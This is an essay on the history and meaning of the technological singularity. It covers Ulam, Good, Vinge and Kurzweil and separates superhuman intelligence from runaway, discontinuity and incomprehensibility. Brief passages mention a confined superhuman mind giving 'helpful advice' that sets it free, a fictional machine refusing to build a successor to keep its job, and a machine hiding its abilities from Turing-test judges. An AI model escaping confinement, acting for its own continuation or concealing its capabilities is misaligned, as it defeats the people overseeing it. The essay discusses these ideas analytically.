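# Whether "the singularity" means more than superhuman intelligence

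## What is being compared, and what would count as a renaming

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point in the future when technological change becomes so fast or deep that it alters the course of human history. Most accounts connect it with superhuman intelligence, meaning intellectual ability well above that of the ablest people, whether in a machine, a network, an enhanced human or a group. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge made such intelligence central to the idea, while the inventor Ray Kurzweil gave more weight to the exponential growth of information technology. Popular accounts often treat the singularity and superhuman intelligence as the same thing. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*, for example, says that a 1965 paper originated the concept "later known as" the singularity, and that this concept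 "anticipates the eventual existence of superhuman intelligence". On that account, "singularity" is just a newer name for superhuman intelligence.

The alternative is that people who speak of a singularity add something. They may add a runaway, in which intelligent machines design better machines, which design better ones again. They may add a discontinuity, a break after which the earlier trend or the earlier rules no longer describe events. Or they may add incomprehensibility, the claim that present-day people could not understand the world after the change. (This last is a stronger claim than it looks. Nobody can predict the details of next year's news, but most people will understand it when it comes.)

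"The singularity" refers to an event, so it should be compared with the *arrival* of superhuman intelligence rather than with superhuman intelligence itself, which is an ability.

### Two texts that precede Vinge

*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) quotes a 1958 obituary and a 1965 technical paper as predecessors. The word "singularity" comes from the obituary, and the idea of a superhuman machine comes from the paper.

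The obituary is Ulam (1958), *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, a memoir of the mathematician by his friend and colleague Stanislaw Ulam. Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and changes in how people live. He wrote that this progress gives the appearance of approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs "as we know them" could not continue. The passage is about technology in general and its effects on ordinary life, and it doesn't mention superhuman minds. Just before it, Ulam quotes von Neumann's worry that people might one day lose their curiosity about science. A few pages later, Ulam describes von Neumann's unfinished theory of automata and his interest in the nervous system, but he doesn't connect either with the singularity.

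This is thin evidence about what von Neumann himself believed. Ulam put the remark about curiosity in quotation marks but not the remark about the singularity, so the word may be von Neumann's or Ulam's own. He also did not date the conversation, and the two had been friends for 25 years. The wording was at least not a slip in the final edit. Letters between Oppenheimer and Ulam (1958) accompany a draft that Ulam sent to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer on 30 December 1957, and the sentence about the singularity is identical in the draft and the published version, though Ulam changed other phrases nearby. Vinge thought von Neumann seemed to be thinking of "normal progress" and not of superhuman intellect. That fits the passage, although Ulam does not rule out superhuman minds by leaving them unmentioned.

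In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He argued that machine design is itself intellectual work, so such a machine would do it better than people and could produce successors superior to itself. He thought the result would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" in which people fell far behind. Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

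Good's argument depends largely on his definition of the machine, which surpasses people at *every* intellectual activity and therefore at designing machines. A system that was far better than any person at mathematics and medicine but mediocre at engineering would be superhuman in the ordinary sense, and the argument would not apply to it. Even if a machine could design better machines, it would not follow that an explosion would occur. Good saw part of this problem. He mentioned a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job, and he answered that such a machine could still improve itself step by step by acquiring new equipment.

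Good did not use the word "singularity" in the paper, but he came near one of the added claims when he wrote in his conclusions that the explosion would transform society "in an unimaginable way". He did not argue for this, and it is hard to tell whether he meant that people could not understand the result or only that nobody in 1965 could picture it.

Writers had discussed superhuman machines for several years before Ulam's obituary appeared. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, quotes Alan Turing in 1951 on machines that would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". Good cited his own book review from the same year in support of the explosion, and Good (1959), in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, already described a machine designing a better machine, followed by an "explosion". Ulam also used "singularity" for something else, so it is unlikely that the word began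 as a new label for superhuman machines. This history does not show what the word means now, because meanings change, and Vinge himself later made superhumanity the essence of the Singularity.

### What a singularity is in mathematics and physics

In mathematics a singularity is a point at which a function stops behaving regularly. The standard illustration is

f(t) = 1/(T − t),

where t is time and T is some fixed date. Ten years before T the value is 0.1. One year before, it is 1, and a tenth of a year before, it is 10. To double, the function needs half of whatever time remains: from ten years out the first doubling takes five years, the next two and a half, the next one and a quarter. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into the ten years, and at T itself the formula calls for a division by zero and gives no value at all. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity.

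By contrast, a quantity that grows exponentially, such as one that doubles every year, becomes enormous but is finite on every date. No point on the curve is special either, because an early stretch, when rescaled, has the same shape as a later one. So someone who says only that technology grows exponentially has not described a singularity in the mathematical sense, however steep the graph. The kind of growth that would follow from machines improving machines depends on the equation used to model it.

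A function can also be singular at a point without going to infinity there. The absolute value of t stays small near zero, but it has a sharp corner at zero, where its slope jumps from −1 to +1. A break in a historical trend could also be abrupt but modest in size. An *essential* singularity is much more extreme. The function 1/(T − t) goes to infinity at T in an orderly way, since its reciprocal, T − t, simply passes through zero. But if t ranges over the complex numbers, a function with an essential singularity comes arbitrarily close to every complex value within any neighbourhood of that point, however small.

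Ulam knew the technical meaning of "essential". If he meant it that way, the conversation was about a future that could not be extrapolated from the past, which is a stronger claim than very fast progress. On the next page he describes von Neumann's way of forecasting political events from history as "a sort of analytic continuation", a technique for extending a function beyond the region where it is known. The technique cannot extend a function through a singularity. But "essential" is also an everyday English word, and Ulam was writing an often humorous memoir, so the sentence is only weak evidence that he meant the technical sense.

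Physicists use "singularity" for a place where a quantity in their theory grows without limit and the equations stop giving answers. In general relativity, this happens to the curvature of space and time at the centre of a black hole. Most physicists take it as a sign that the theory no longer applies there, not that anything is literally infinite. The same caution applies when 1/(T − t) represents population, output or machine ability. Some limit that the formula leaves out would make it false long before T, so a singularity in a model marks a date by which the model must have failed.

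An event horizon is different from a singularity, although writers on the technological singularity often borrow both images at once. The horizon is the boundary around a black hole, and light from inside it cannot reach an observer outside. In the theory, the curvature at the horizon is finite, and it is weaker for larger black holes. A traveller falling into a very large one would notice nothing unusual when crossing the horizon. The horizon limits what an observer outside can see, and a traveller who has crossed it is no longer outside.

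The images of a singularity and a horizon support different claims about the future. Runaway progress and discontinuity resemble a singularity because they concern the course of events, while incomprehensibility resembles a horizon because it concerns what certain observers can know. Progress might follow a smooth curve even as events became incomprehensible to unaided people, and enhanced people might still understand them easily. Progress might also break sharply from its trend, as happens in a great war, and leave a world that anyone could describe.

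### Three things "merely a renaming" could mean

Someone who calls the singularity a mere renaming of superhuman intelligence might be making any of three claims, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

In the strictest sense, "the singularity" renames "superhuman intelligence" only if the two expressions have the same meaning, as "bachelor" and "unmarried man" do. If they do, a forecaster who expects machines to surpass people at every intellectual task by 2040, but expects life to go on much as before, contradicts herself when she says that superhuman intelligence will come and the singularity will not. The relevant evidence is how the words are defined and used, not measurements of machines. Since authors can define a term as they like, the expressions may be synonyms for one author and not for another, so it is always necessary to specify whose sense of "singularity" is meant.

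Nobody needs an argument to get from "bachelor" to "unmarried man", but Good needed one to get from the ultraintelligent machine to the explosion, with a premise about machine design and a reply to an objection. If "singularity" means the explosion, it does not mean the same as "ultraintelligent machine", even if Good was right that the machine would bring about the explosion.

A looser claim is that the two expressions describe the same event in different ways. The usual example in philosophy is the morning star and the evening star. The first is the bright body seen before sunrise, the second is the one seen after sunset, and both are the planet Venus. The names differ in meaning, and a person could understand both and still deny that they refer to one object. It took observation of the sky to settle the matter. In the same way, "the arrival of superhuman intelligence" and "the singularity"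 might differ in meaning and still refer to the same day in history.

The singularity has not happened, so the evidence has to come from the dates and descriptions that authors give. A writer who expects superhuman machines in one decade and the great break two decades later is describing two events, whatever he calls them. The order in which a writer places events can show this just as well. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, first published in 1962, Good (2011) imagined engineers building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then of a human baby, then of "the baby Newton and better". People would educate this last machine, teach it how it worked and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good expected explosive progress in science only "at this stage". The machine with more latent intelligence than Newton therefore comes some time before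 the explosion, though Good did not say how long its education would take.

The third claim is that, given the facts of the world, superhuman intelligence always leads to the singularity. Similarly, water at sea level boils when it reaches 100 °C, even though "boiling" does not mean "being at 100 °C" and water in a pressure cooker does not boil at that temperature. To judge the claim about machines, we need to know under what conditions superhuman intelligence would lead to the singularity, and whether those conditions hold. The useful evidence is models and measurements of how much each improvement helps with the next, whether research speeds up when machines do more of it, and how well people follow the reasoning of stronger players.

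In 1962, Good did not treat the conditions as certain. He considered that machine intelligence might have a "ceiling" that would leave machines immensely useful but uninspired, so that explosive progress would have to come from specially bred human geniuses. He thought it "odds on" that there was no such ceiling. In a note, he raised the possibility that a brain above a certain size would have insuperable problems of organisation, as firms and countries can. An editor of the volume added that some problems might resist even a very good artificial intelligence for a very long time. If the ceiling exists but is somewhat above the ablest human, superhuman intelligence could arrive and the runaway would stop almost as soon as it started. The definition of superhuman intelligence allows for this.

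The answer also depends on how strictly the second term is defined. Good explained in another note that by "explosive" he meant far faster than had ever occurred before in any science. Machines could meet that demanding standard without any quantity heading for infinity at a definite date, and without anyone finding the results incomprehensible. A model or measurement that supports Good's explosion may therefore give no support to a finite-time singularity.

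These claims differ in strength. If the two expressions had the same meaning, they would pick out the same event, and neither could occur without the other. But two things can always occur together without their names having the same meaning. Lightning always produces thunder, yet "thunder" is not another name for lightning. Similarly, even if someone proved that superhuman intelligence always leads to a runaway, the runaway would still be a separate thing that people could study, hasten or try to prevent. A singularity in the sense of Ulam's recollection, in which human affairs "as we know them" come to an end, could also occur without any superhuman mind, through people's use of ordinary technology.

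## What Vinge wrote, from 1983 to 2008

Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer who taught at San Diego State University, returned to the singularity in essays and talks for about three decades. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry quotes a 2001 interview in which he recalled first using the term on a scientific panel in 1982. He then wrote a piece of about 900 words for the January 1983 issue of the magazine *Omni*. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he calls it his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". Over the next 25 years he changed both his wording and the claims he attached to the word.

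### A wall across the future

In the *Omni* piece, which *The Singularity* (Wood, 2023) quotes at length, Vinge wrote that people had reached the point of speeding up the evolution of intelligence. Human intelligence took millions of years to evolve, and he expected people to produce an equivalent advance in a fraction of that time. He thought it hardly mattered whether they worked in silicon or in DNA. Once they had created intelligences greater than their own, human history would reach "a kind of singularity". He called this transition as "impenetrable" as the centre of a black hole, and he expected the world after it to be far beyond human understanding.

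So from the start, Vinge used the word to claim more than the arrival of greater intelligences. He also predicted that their arrival would bring history to a point beyond which we could not understand the world. The passage doesn't mention machines designing better machines, because the new minds alone are enough to put the world beyond our understanding. His comparison to the centre of a black hole is slightly muddled, since it is the horizon that hides things from an outside observer.

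He added, in a remark the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction also quotes, that anyone who wants to set a story more than a century ahead needs a nuclear war in between, so that the world remains intelligible. A nuclear war would be an extreme break in history, but Vinge saw it as a way to avoid the singularity, because people could still understand the world that came after it. The remark is half a joke, but it suggests that in 1983 he did not count a discontinuity as a singularity unless it also left people unable to understand what followed.

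### Four routes and a faster pace

Vinge gave the idea its best-known form in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, which he wrote for a symposium that NASA and the Ohio Aerospace Institute sponsored in March 1993. He listed four ways in which technology might produce superhuman intelligence:

- Engineers might build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- A large computer network might "wake up", together with its users, as a superhuman entity.
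- The connection between people and computers might become so close that the users themselves count as superhuman.
- Biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect directly.

Every route except the biological one depends largely on better hardware. Vinge extrapolated from the steady trend in hardware and wrote that he would be surprised if "this event" came before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge gave much of the essay to ways of reaching superhuman intelligence by enhancing people, which he called Intelligence Amplification. He thought this would probably be much easier than building a mind from nothing, because the human brain already contains solutions to the hardest problems. His proposals ranged from chess tournaments for teams of people and computers to experiments on animal embryos whose brains would develop around an electronic grid. He therefore never used "the Singularity"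 as another name for a superhuman machine, since an enhanced person could also bring it about.

Vinge argued that progress would be much faster once superhuman intelligence was driving it, and that this progress would include making still more intelligent beings in still less time. He supported this with an analogy from evolution. Animals adapt and make inventions, but often no faster than natural selection can work, because they have to try things out in the world. People can run "what if" experiments in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought beings that ran such experiments at much higher speeds would be as different from people as people are from the lower animals.

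The analogy is better evidence for faster progress than for a runaway. It gives one example of progress jumping in speed when a new kind of mind appeared. But the human ability to simulate did not quickly produce a better simulator. On Vinge's own account, that has taken all of human history so far. In support of a runaway, he wrote only that there "seems no reason why" progress would not involve creating more intelligent entities. Good had considered a possible reason in 1962, that machine intelligence might have a ceiling.

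Vinge called the result "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control". But if each generation of minds multiplied ability by the same factor in less time than the generation before, growth would be faster than exponential. He does not seem to have meant "exponential" in its strict mathematical sense.

Then he wrote, "I think it's fair to call this event a singularity." It is hard to tell which event he meant. Earlier in the essay, "this event" was the creation of superhuman intelligence, which he expected between 2005 and 2030. But just before the quoted sentence he described the runaway and the throwing away of all previous rules, and just after it he described "a point where our models must be discarded". The Singularity could therefore be the creation of superhuman intelligence, which then causes the runaway, or it could be the runaway itself.

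In notes for a later talk, Vinge (2010) recalled saying that he would be surprised if *the Singularity* happened before 2005 or after 2030. By then, at least, he used the word for the event he had dated in 1993. This is fairly good evidence that he expected the first superhuman mind and a runaway at about the same time, but weak evidence that he thought the two terms meant the same thing. Someone who expects the runaway within months of the first superhuman mind can give one 25-year window for both without deciding whether they are one event or two.

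Vinge's 1993 essay again described a wall across the future, this time as "an opaque wall". He wrote that science fiction writers felt it first, because they try to tell specific stories about what technology may do. They could once set their most extravagant ideas millions of years ahead, but now their careful extrapolations led into the unknowable "soon". This account describes writers' difficulty in forecasting the future. To argue that people could not understand that future, Vinge needed the new minds to be different in kind from human minds.

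### Weak and strong superhumanity

He came to that difference through a question about safety. The engineer Eric Drexler had argued that people could confine superhuman machines and still use their results. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house, with limited access to the outside, by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. Within a few years of their own time, he thought, the prisoners would surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free. At that ratio, a prisoner could plan for a decade in little more than five minutes of the masters' time.

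Vinge called a human-equivalent mind that runs faster "weak superhumanity". Strong superhumanity would be "more than cranking up the clock speed", though he admitted that it was hard to say precisely what it would be like. He asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would gain any human insight from a thousand years of dog life. He thought the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind first.

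Even a weakly superhuman mind could greatly accelerate research. At a million times human speed, it would do about 19,000 years of thinking in a week, although experiments would still run at the speed of the outside world. (Vinge thought such an entity would probably burn out within a few weeks of outside time.) But weak superhumanity gives little reason to expect ideas that people couldn't understand. A person could have had any of the mind's thoughts, and a patient reader could follow any of them, even if nobody lived long enough to read them all. Only strong superhumanity gives a reason to expect ideas that no unaided person could follow at any speed.

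Vinge thought most speculation relied on the weak kind and that the strong kind was the better guide to the world after the Singularity. Near the end of the essay he imagined minds that communicate far faster than speech allows, copy and merge pieces of themselves, and have a self-awareness that grows or shrinks to suit the problem. He called these "essential features of strong superhumanity and the Singularity". Speeding up a human mind would not by itself give it any of these features, so here Vinge seems to have tied the Singularity to strong superhumanity alone.

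### Two essences

In the same essay, Vinge described the essence of the Singularity in two different ways. He first remarked that von Neumann appeared to be "still thinking of normal progress" when he spoke of a singularity, whereas for Vinge, "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity". Later, describing how the Singularity might fail to happen, he wrote that there would never be "the intellectual runaway which is the essence of the Singularity".

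This was probably more than a slip. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a reworded version of the essay, keeps both sentences, changing only "which" to "that" in the one about the runaway. Whoever revised the wording apparently saw no conflict between the two sentences.

If superhumanity is the definition, the Singularity happens when superhuman intelligence arrives, whatever comes next. If engineers built one superhuman computer that solved many hard problems but never managed to design a better computer, the Singularity would still have happened. A runaway would be a prediction about what follows, and the definition would hold even if that prediction proved false. This definition is the closest Vinge came to using "singularity" as a new name for the arrival of superhuman intelligence.

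Superhuman intelligence already exists by some of Vinge's own standards. He thought that in 1993 a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get the maximum score on any written intelligence test. In a later talk, Vinge (2005) called humanity "already a greater-than-human source of wisdom". If teams and societies can be superhuman, the definition needs either a very high threshold or a further condition to place the Singularity in the future.

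If the Singularity is defined as the intellectual runaway, superhuman intelligence is a cause or an early stage of it. A superhuman computer that never managed to design a better one would not bring about a Singularity. The Singularity would also be harder to date, because people who saw the first superhuman machine would not know whether better ones would follow.

| What happens | If superhumanity is the essence | If the intellectual runaway is the essence |
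|---|---|---|
| A superhuman machine designs a better one, and each successor arrives sooner than the last | Singularity | Singularity |
| A superhuman machine cannot design a better one | Singularity | No Singularity |
| Ordinary technology advances quickly, but nobody creates a superhuman mind | No Singularity | No Singularity |

Vinge discussed a future in which superhuman intelligence is followed by a runaway, and one in which neither occurs. Under both definitions, the first is a singularity and the second is not. He did not discuss superhuman intelligence without a runaway, which would have forced him to choose between the definitions.

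His account of the future with neither drew on the molecular biologist Gunther Stent, who had forecast an end of progress in *The Coming of the Golden Age* (1969). Vinge suggested that single neurons might compute far more than most researchers believed, which would put the hardware of the early 1990s as much as ten orders of magnitude short of the brain. In that case, hardware would improve until the early 2000s and then level off, because nobody could automate the design work needed for further improvement. People would have very powerful machines, none of which ever "woke up". They would probably see this as a golden age, but it would also be the end of progress. Vinge noted that Stent himself had said transhuman intelligence would be enough to upset the forecast.

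Vinge still held this view in 1998, when he replied to a group of commentators. He agreed with the philosopher Nick Bostrom that nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules, would not lead to a singularity without superintelligence. Tools and design problems would become too complex for people, and overall progress would level off. He also made up a law to explain such a failure, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which the maximum possible effectiveness of software grows only as the logarithm of the effectiveness of hardware. Each doubling of hardware effectiveness would then add a fixed amount to what software could do, so exponential progress in hardware would bring only linear progress in software. Vinge did not claim that the law was true, and he admitted that he had no measure of "effectiveness".

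Stent's golden age helps to explain what Vinge meant by calling superhumanity the essence. Vinge supported the statement by forecasting that without superhumanity there would be "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". A forecast would be an odd way to support a definition, so he may have meant that superhumanity is the indispensable *cause* of the Singularity, while the Singularity itself consists of the runaway. The two statements would then be compatible.

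A 2001 interview, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, supports the same reading. In it, Vinge agreed with von Neumann that the future would become unknowable, but said that for him the "fundamental reason" for the singularity was that technology creates something smarter than human. By that account, he and von Neumann expected a similar change but disagreed about its cause. By then, however, Vinge had stopped treating the runaway as essential.

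### The two-point summary

In September 1998 the economist Robin Hanson organised a discussion of Vinge's concept on the mailing list of the Extropians, enthusiasts for technology and human enhancement. In a message dated 16 September, Vinge (1998, *Singularity*) reduced his position to two points. He wrote that creating superhuman intelligence is plausible if technical progress continues for another few years, and that it would yield forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past".

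Neither point mentions a runaway. Vinge added that they left the form of the post-human world "not at all specified or restricted", and he sorted the possibilities into three groups: no singularity, or none that people recognise; a hard takeoff (a very fast transition); and a soft takeoff (a gradual one). A gradual transition therefore counts as a singularity too.

He also ranked the scenarios by likelihood, though he called it foolish to bet. He put a very hard takeoff first and a failure to manage software complexity second. Intelligence Amplification tied for third with a scenario from the book *Metaman*, in which human society and its technology grow into a superhuman being. Vinge expected the *Metaman* scenario to be very gentle. He recalled that at an AI conference in 1982, an audience member had suggested that it had already happened centuries ago.

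So Vinge thought a hard takeoff was the most likely outcome but left it out of his summary of the concept. In 1993 he had called it the essence of the singularity, and now he treated it as a forecast. In his replies to the commentators, he likewise called a near-vertical rise in progress only a plausible side effect of superintelligence. Hanson was disappointed and concluded, in Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), a selection of posts from the discussion, that Vinge seemed to mean just "big changes will come when we get superhumans".

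That is a little unfair, because Vinge did specify one feature of the changes, that people would find the new progress harder to understand. But this is much weaker than his 1983 claim of a world "far beyond our understanding", because progress can be "less understandable" and still be partly understood. Without the word "qualitatively", the weaker claim would be trivial, since any branch of science that became more specialised would qualify. Vinge wrote that his intuition still favoured the stronger claim, but he left it out of the summary.

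The summary leaves open the case of uploads, which are human minds copied into computers. Some of the commentators had discussed them, and Vinge replied that he had not written them off. In the most conservative version, uploads would be only weakly superhuman and the uploaded people "would not become much greater within themselves", but the outside world would still be facing a form of superhumanity. Uploads would therefore satisfy his point about superhuman intelligence. It is doubtful that they would satisfy his point about understanding, because a fast human mind would produce more work, but still human work. Vinge did not discuss whether a world of uploads that stayed understandable would count as a singularity.

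### Why "singularity" and not "horizon"

Some people in the discussion thought "horizon" would be a better word. As Finney and colleagues record, Michael Lorrey argued that the singularity is only the limit of what a person can foresee. As people became more intelligent, they would see further, so the singularity would always be in the future.

In *Singularity*, Vinge (1998) agreed in a second message, dated 19 September, that a person who became greater than human would more properly regard the singularity as a horizon. This concession is important because it makes incomprehensibility depend on the observer. He had hinted at this in 1993, when he wrote that the change would throw away all previous rules "from the human point of view". But he gave two reasons for keeping the word "singularity".

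One was the size of the change. He thought the word "horizon" suggests earlier technological changes, which people could adapt to because the human mind is flexible. He expected this change to be more like the difference between a chimpanzee and a human, although he granted that enhanced participants "might take it in stride". So the argument from size applies mainly to unenhanced people.

His other reason was that travellers who cross a horizon are still the same people on the other side, and Vinge doubted that this would be true here. When a four-cell embryo becomes a child, the change is so large that calling the child merely an enhanced embryo seemed wrong to him. He also imagined distributed computer systems in which some processes were at least as capable as a person. It would be hard to tell where one self ended and another began there, or to describe the change as "us" moving on to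 better things.

This worry about identity goes beyond runaway, discontinuity and incomprehensibility, and superhuman intelligence could arise without raising it. It applies to routes to superhuman intelligence that change or merge people. If engineers built a superhuman computer in a sealed laboratory, everyone outside would still be the same person.

In his replies to the commentators, Vinge wrote that the greatest weakness of the word "singularity" was probably its implication that something becomes infinite, "which I certainly did not mean". He had wanted to convey a limit to prediction, and a place where a smooth, simple model fails and people need a more complicated one. He liked "the transcendence" as an alternative, though he saw that it could sound religious. His singularity is closer to the sharp corner in the graph of |t| at t = 0 than to 1/(T − t), which grows without limit as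 t approaches T.

Vinge (2005) returned to the choice of word at a conference in September 2005. He began with the exponential improvement of computers and asked what its most important application would be. His answer was "the development of creativity and intellect that surpasses present-day humans". He then asked why anyone should call "this transition" the Technological Singularity. In mathematics, he explained, a singularity is a place where some regularity is lost, though nothing need become infinite. In physics, it is a place where the rules change profoundly and what lies beyond is "intrinsically less knowable/predictable than before".

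In the talk, Vinge first identified the transition by the arrival of superhuman intellect, then explained the name by the effects he expected. Someone can understand his description of the transition without accepting his reasons for the name. He also wrote "knowable/predictable", which doesn't separate what we can't understand from what we merely can't predict.

He still thought the transition could be slow or fast. A soft takeoff would take years, and people might disagree about when it began and ended. A hard takeoff might take less than 100 hours and come without obvious warning. If people can disagree about when a transition began, it need not involve a sudden break. The change of rules would still be real, much as the change from village life to city life is real although it has no exact date.

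Vinge (2008) returned to the subject in *Signs of the singularity*, published in a special issue of the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge's Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum* lists his five scenarios: the four routes from 1993 and "Digital Gaia", in which a network of tiny processors embedded in everyday objects becomes effective enough to count as a superhuman being. Each scenario is a way for something superhuman to come into existence. How fast the world would change afterwards is a separate question, on which Vinge again favoured a hard takeoff. He imagined researchers trying variants of a theory until one experiment worked and transformed the world within hours.

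Vinge gave two grounds for this in the passage that Gizmodo quotes, and neither is strong. One was the speed of malicious software such as the Slammer worm, which spread across the internet in 2003. But a worm copies itself without improving the copies, so its speed is not evidence of how fast a program can become more intelligent. The other was the rise of humans. Early humans could change things orders of magnitude faster than other animals, and Vinge thought that more advanced systems might bring "a similar incredible runaway". The human case supports a large increase in speed, but it unfolded over a great many generations, so it gives no reason to expect a runaway within hours.

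Other people's descriptions of the singularity varied a good deal that year, and some left out either its cause or its effect. The bibliographic abstract for Vinge's article describes it only as the possibility that machines will equal or exceed human intelligence, while Gizmodo calls it the moment when society becomes incomprehensible to people who lived in the past.

### Definition, cause and prediction

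Vinge's steadiest claim was that superhuman intelligence would cause the Singularity. In his 1993 essay, he called its creation the "precise cause" of a change comparable to the rise of human life. He consistently treated superhuman intelligence as necessary for his Singularity, which is why he distinguished von Neumann's remark from his own idea and accepted Stent's golden age as the alternative.

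The definition is less steady, but the best reading is that the Singularity is a transition caused by superhuman intelligence, after which the old models fail and unenhanced people face a new kind of difficulty in understanding progress. This fits Vinge's 1983 piece, the naming passage of 1993, the two points of 1998 and the reasons he gave for the word in 2005. The strongest evidence against this reading is that he called superhumanity the essence of the Singularity and often used the word for the arrival of superhuman intelligence itself. But writers who are confident that one thing will cause another often use one name for both, and Vinge usually went on to argue for the effects, which he would not have needed to do if they were part of what "superhuman" meant.

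The dates and the hard takeoff are predictions. From 1998 on, the runaway is also a prediction, although Vinge had called it the essence in 1993. If superhuman intelligence arrived in 2060 and transformed the world gradually over twenty years, Vinge would have been wrong about the timing and the speed, but it could still be a Singularity in his sense. If people could follow its discoveries as easily as they now follow one another's, his claim about understanding would be false, and he would have had little reason to call its arrival a singularity.

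Vinge expected "the arrival of superhuman intelligence" and "the Singularity" to be the same event, but he did not use the two phrases to mean the same thing. His reasons for expecting superhuman intelligence to bring about the Singularity were mainly analogies. He most often used the rise of humankind, which is a single case, and he never set out the conditions under which it would happen again.

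## What Kurzweil wrote, and where he differs from Vinge

Kurzweil proposed a general law of technological progress and derived the singularity from it, whereas Vinge relied mainly on analogies. Kurzweil's singularity therefore depends less on the arrival of a new kind of mind than Vinge's does.

### From a period of rapid change to a merger

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, defined the Singularity as technological change so fast and deep that it amounts to "a rupture in the fabric of human history". The first chapter of his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, available online as the Kurzweil Library's *The Six Epochs*, describes a future period in which rapid technological change has such a deep impact that "human life will be irreversibly transformed". Neither definition mentions superhuman intelligence. Cheap energy and new medicines would fit the wording of both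 if they transformed human life quickly enough.

Later in the same chapter, however, Kurzweil wrote that the Singularity would be the culmination of a merger between people and their technology, after which there would be no distinction between human and machine. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he made this merger part of the definition. He expects people to connect their brains to layers of virtual neurons in the cloud and so gain millions of times the computing power that biology gave them. "This event is what I mean by the Singularity", he writes.

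A future could meet one of these definitions but not the other. Suppose machines transformed the economy and medicine within ten years, but nobody ever connected a brain to a computer. Human life would have changed irreversibly, which would meet the opening definition from 2005 but not the one from 2024. *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes Kurzweil's Singularity as vaguer than the earlier sense of the term, the arrival of machine superintelligence. That criticism is fair for the 2005 book, but his later definition is more specific.

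### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns is based on the feedback that occurs when people use the tools they have to make better ones, as engineers do when they design new computers on existing ones. If the speed of improvement is proportional to the level already reached, the level grows exponentially. Kurzweil also described a financial feedback. As computing becomes cheaper, people find more uses for it and spend more on developing it, so the rate of exponential growth itself increases. He pointed out that the computer industry grew from a handful of projects in the 1940s to more than a trillion dollars in revenue by 2005.

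Any single method improves slowly at first, then quickly, and then levels off near its limit, so a graph of its progress looks like a stretched letter S. Moore's law, the regular increase in the number of transistors on a chip, is one such S-curve, and in 2001 Kurzweil expected it to end by 2019. But he thought that a new method takes over whenever an old one nears its limit. He plotted the speed per thousand dollars of 49 twentieth-century calculators and computers and found five successive methods: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Across all five, performance for a given cost kept doubling, every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and about every year by 2001. He expected three-dimensional circuits to come next.

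S-curves join into an exponential if each method multiplies performance about a thousandfold before it levels off, and takes about as long as the one before. If the next method comes late or improves performance less, growth slows. Kurzweil's evidence for computing is four changes of method in one industry, but he argued for the much larger claim that the same law governs DNA sequencing, communications and evolution in general.

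He also gave a simple mathematical model. Let V be the computing power that a unit of money buys, and let W be people's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumed that power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge accumulates at a speed proportional to power:

V = aW and dW/dt = bV, so dW/dt = abW.

The solution is an exponential. To include the growing budget, he multiplied V in the second equation by spending, N, which itself grows exponentially. The logarithm of W then grows exponentially, and Kurzweil called this double exponential growth. (The solution he printed for this case contains a slip, because it works out as a constant raised to a power of t², which grows more slowly. But his equations do give a double exponential, and so does the formula he fitted to the 49 machines.)

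Neither solution has a finite-time singularity, but that depends on the first assumption. If computing power rose with the square of knowledge, the same equations would reach infinity at a definite date. Kurzweil called his assumption conservative because independent innovations multiply one another's effects, but he did not use a stronger one.

The model has no term for human or machine intelligence, so nothing in it changes when machines overtake people. Superhuman intelligence enters Kurzweil's account in his reply to critics who said that progress could not keep accelerating because it would become too fast for people to follow. In *The Six Epochs* he agreed that unenhanced people could not keep up, but replied that the shift to nonbiological intelligence would let the trend continue. He expected machines to redesign themselves in an ever faster cycle, much as Good did, but he thought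 the formula for the existing trend already predicted this. He saw superhuman minds as continuing an old trend after human minds have reached their limit, whereas Vinge saw them as starting a new regime.

### Human-level machines in 2029, the Singularity in 2045

In Futurism's *Ray Kurzweil's predictions*, Kurzweil predicts that a machine will pass a valid Turing test, and so reach human-level intelligence, in 2029. (In a Turing test, judges exchange written messages with a machine and with people, and try to tell which is which.) He predicts the Singularity for 2045, when he says people will multiply their own effective intelligence. Since these dates are sixteen years apart, he can't mean the arrival of human-level machines by "the Singularity".

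Less obviously, Kurzweil also doesn't use "the singularity" to mean the arrival of *superhuman* machines. These might come at any time between the two dates, and he expected them early. In 2001 he wrote that a computer that reaches human-level intelligence will "necessarily soar past it", because machines are faster, have better memories and can copy what they learn to one another. In 2024 he argued that a machine able to pass the test would already be far better than the best humans in most fields. It would have to hide this from the judges, because solving any mathematical problem instantly would show that it was a machine.

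Kurzweil distinguishes the Singularity from superhuman intelligence most clearly in the passage of *The Singularity Is Near* that sets its date. He estimated that in the early 2030s the world would add about as much computing capacity each year as all living human brains have combined. He thought this machine intelligence would be more powerful than human intelligence even at equal capacity, because it would combine human pattern recognition with the memory and knowledge-sharing of machines. Yet he wrote that this state of computation "will not represent the Singularity", because it would not yet profoundly expand human intelligence.

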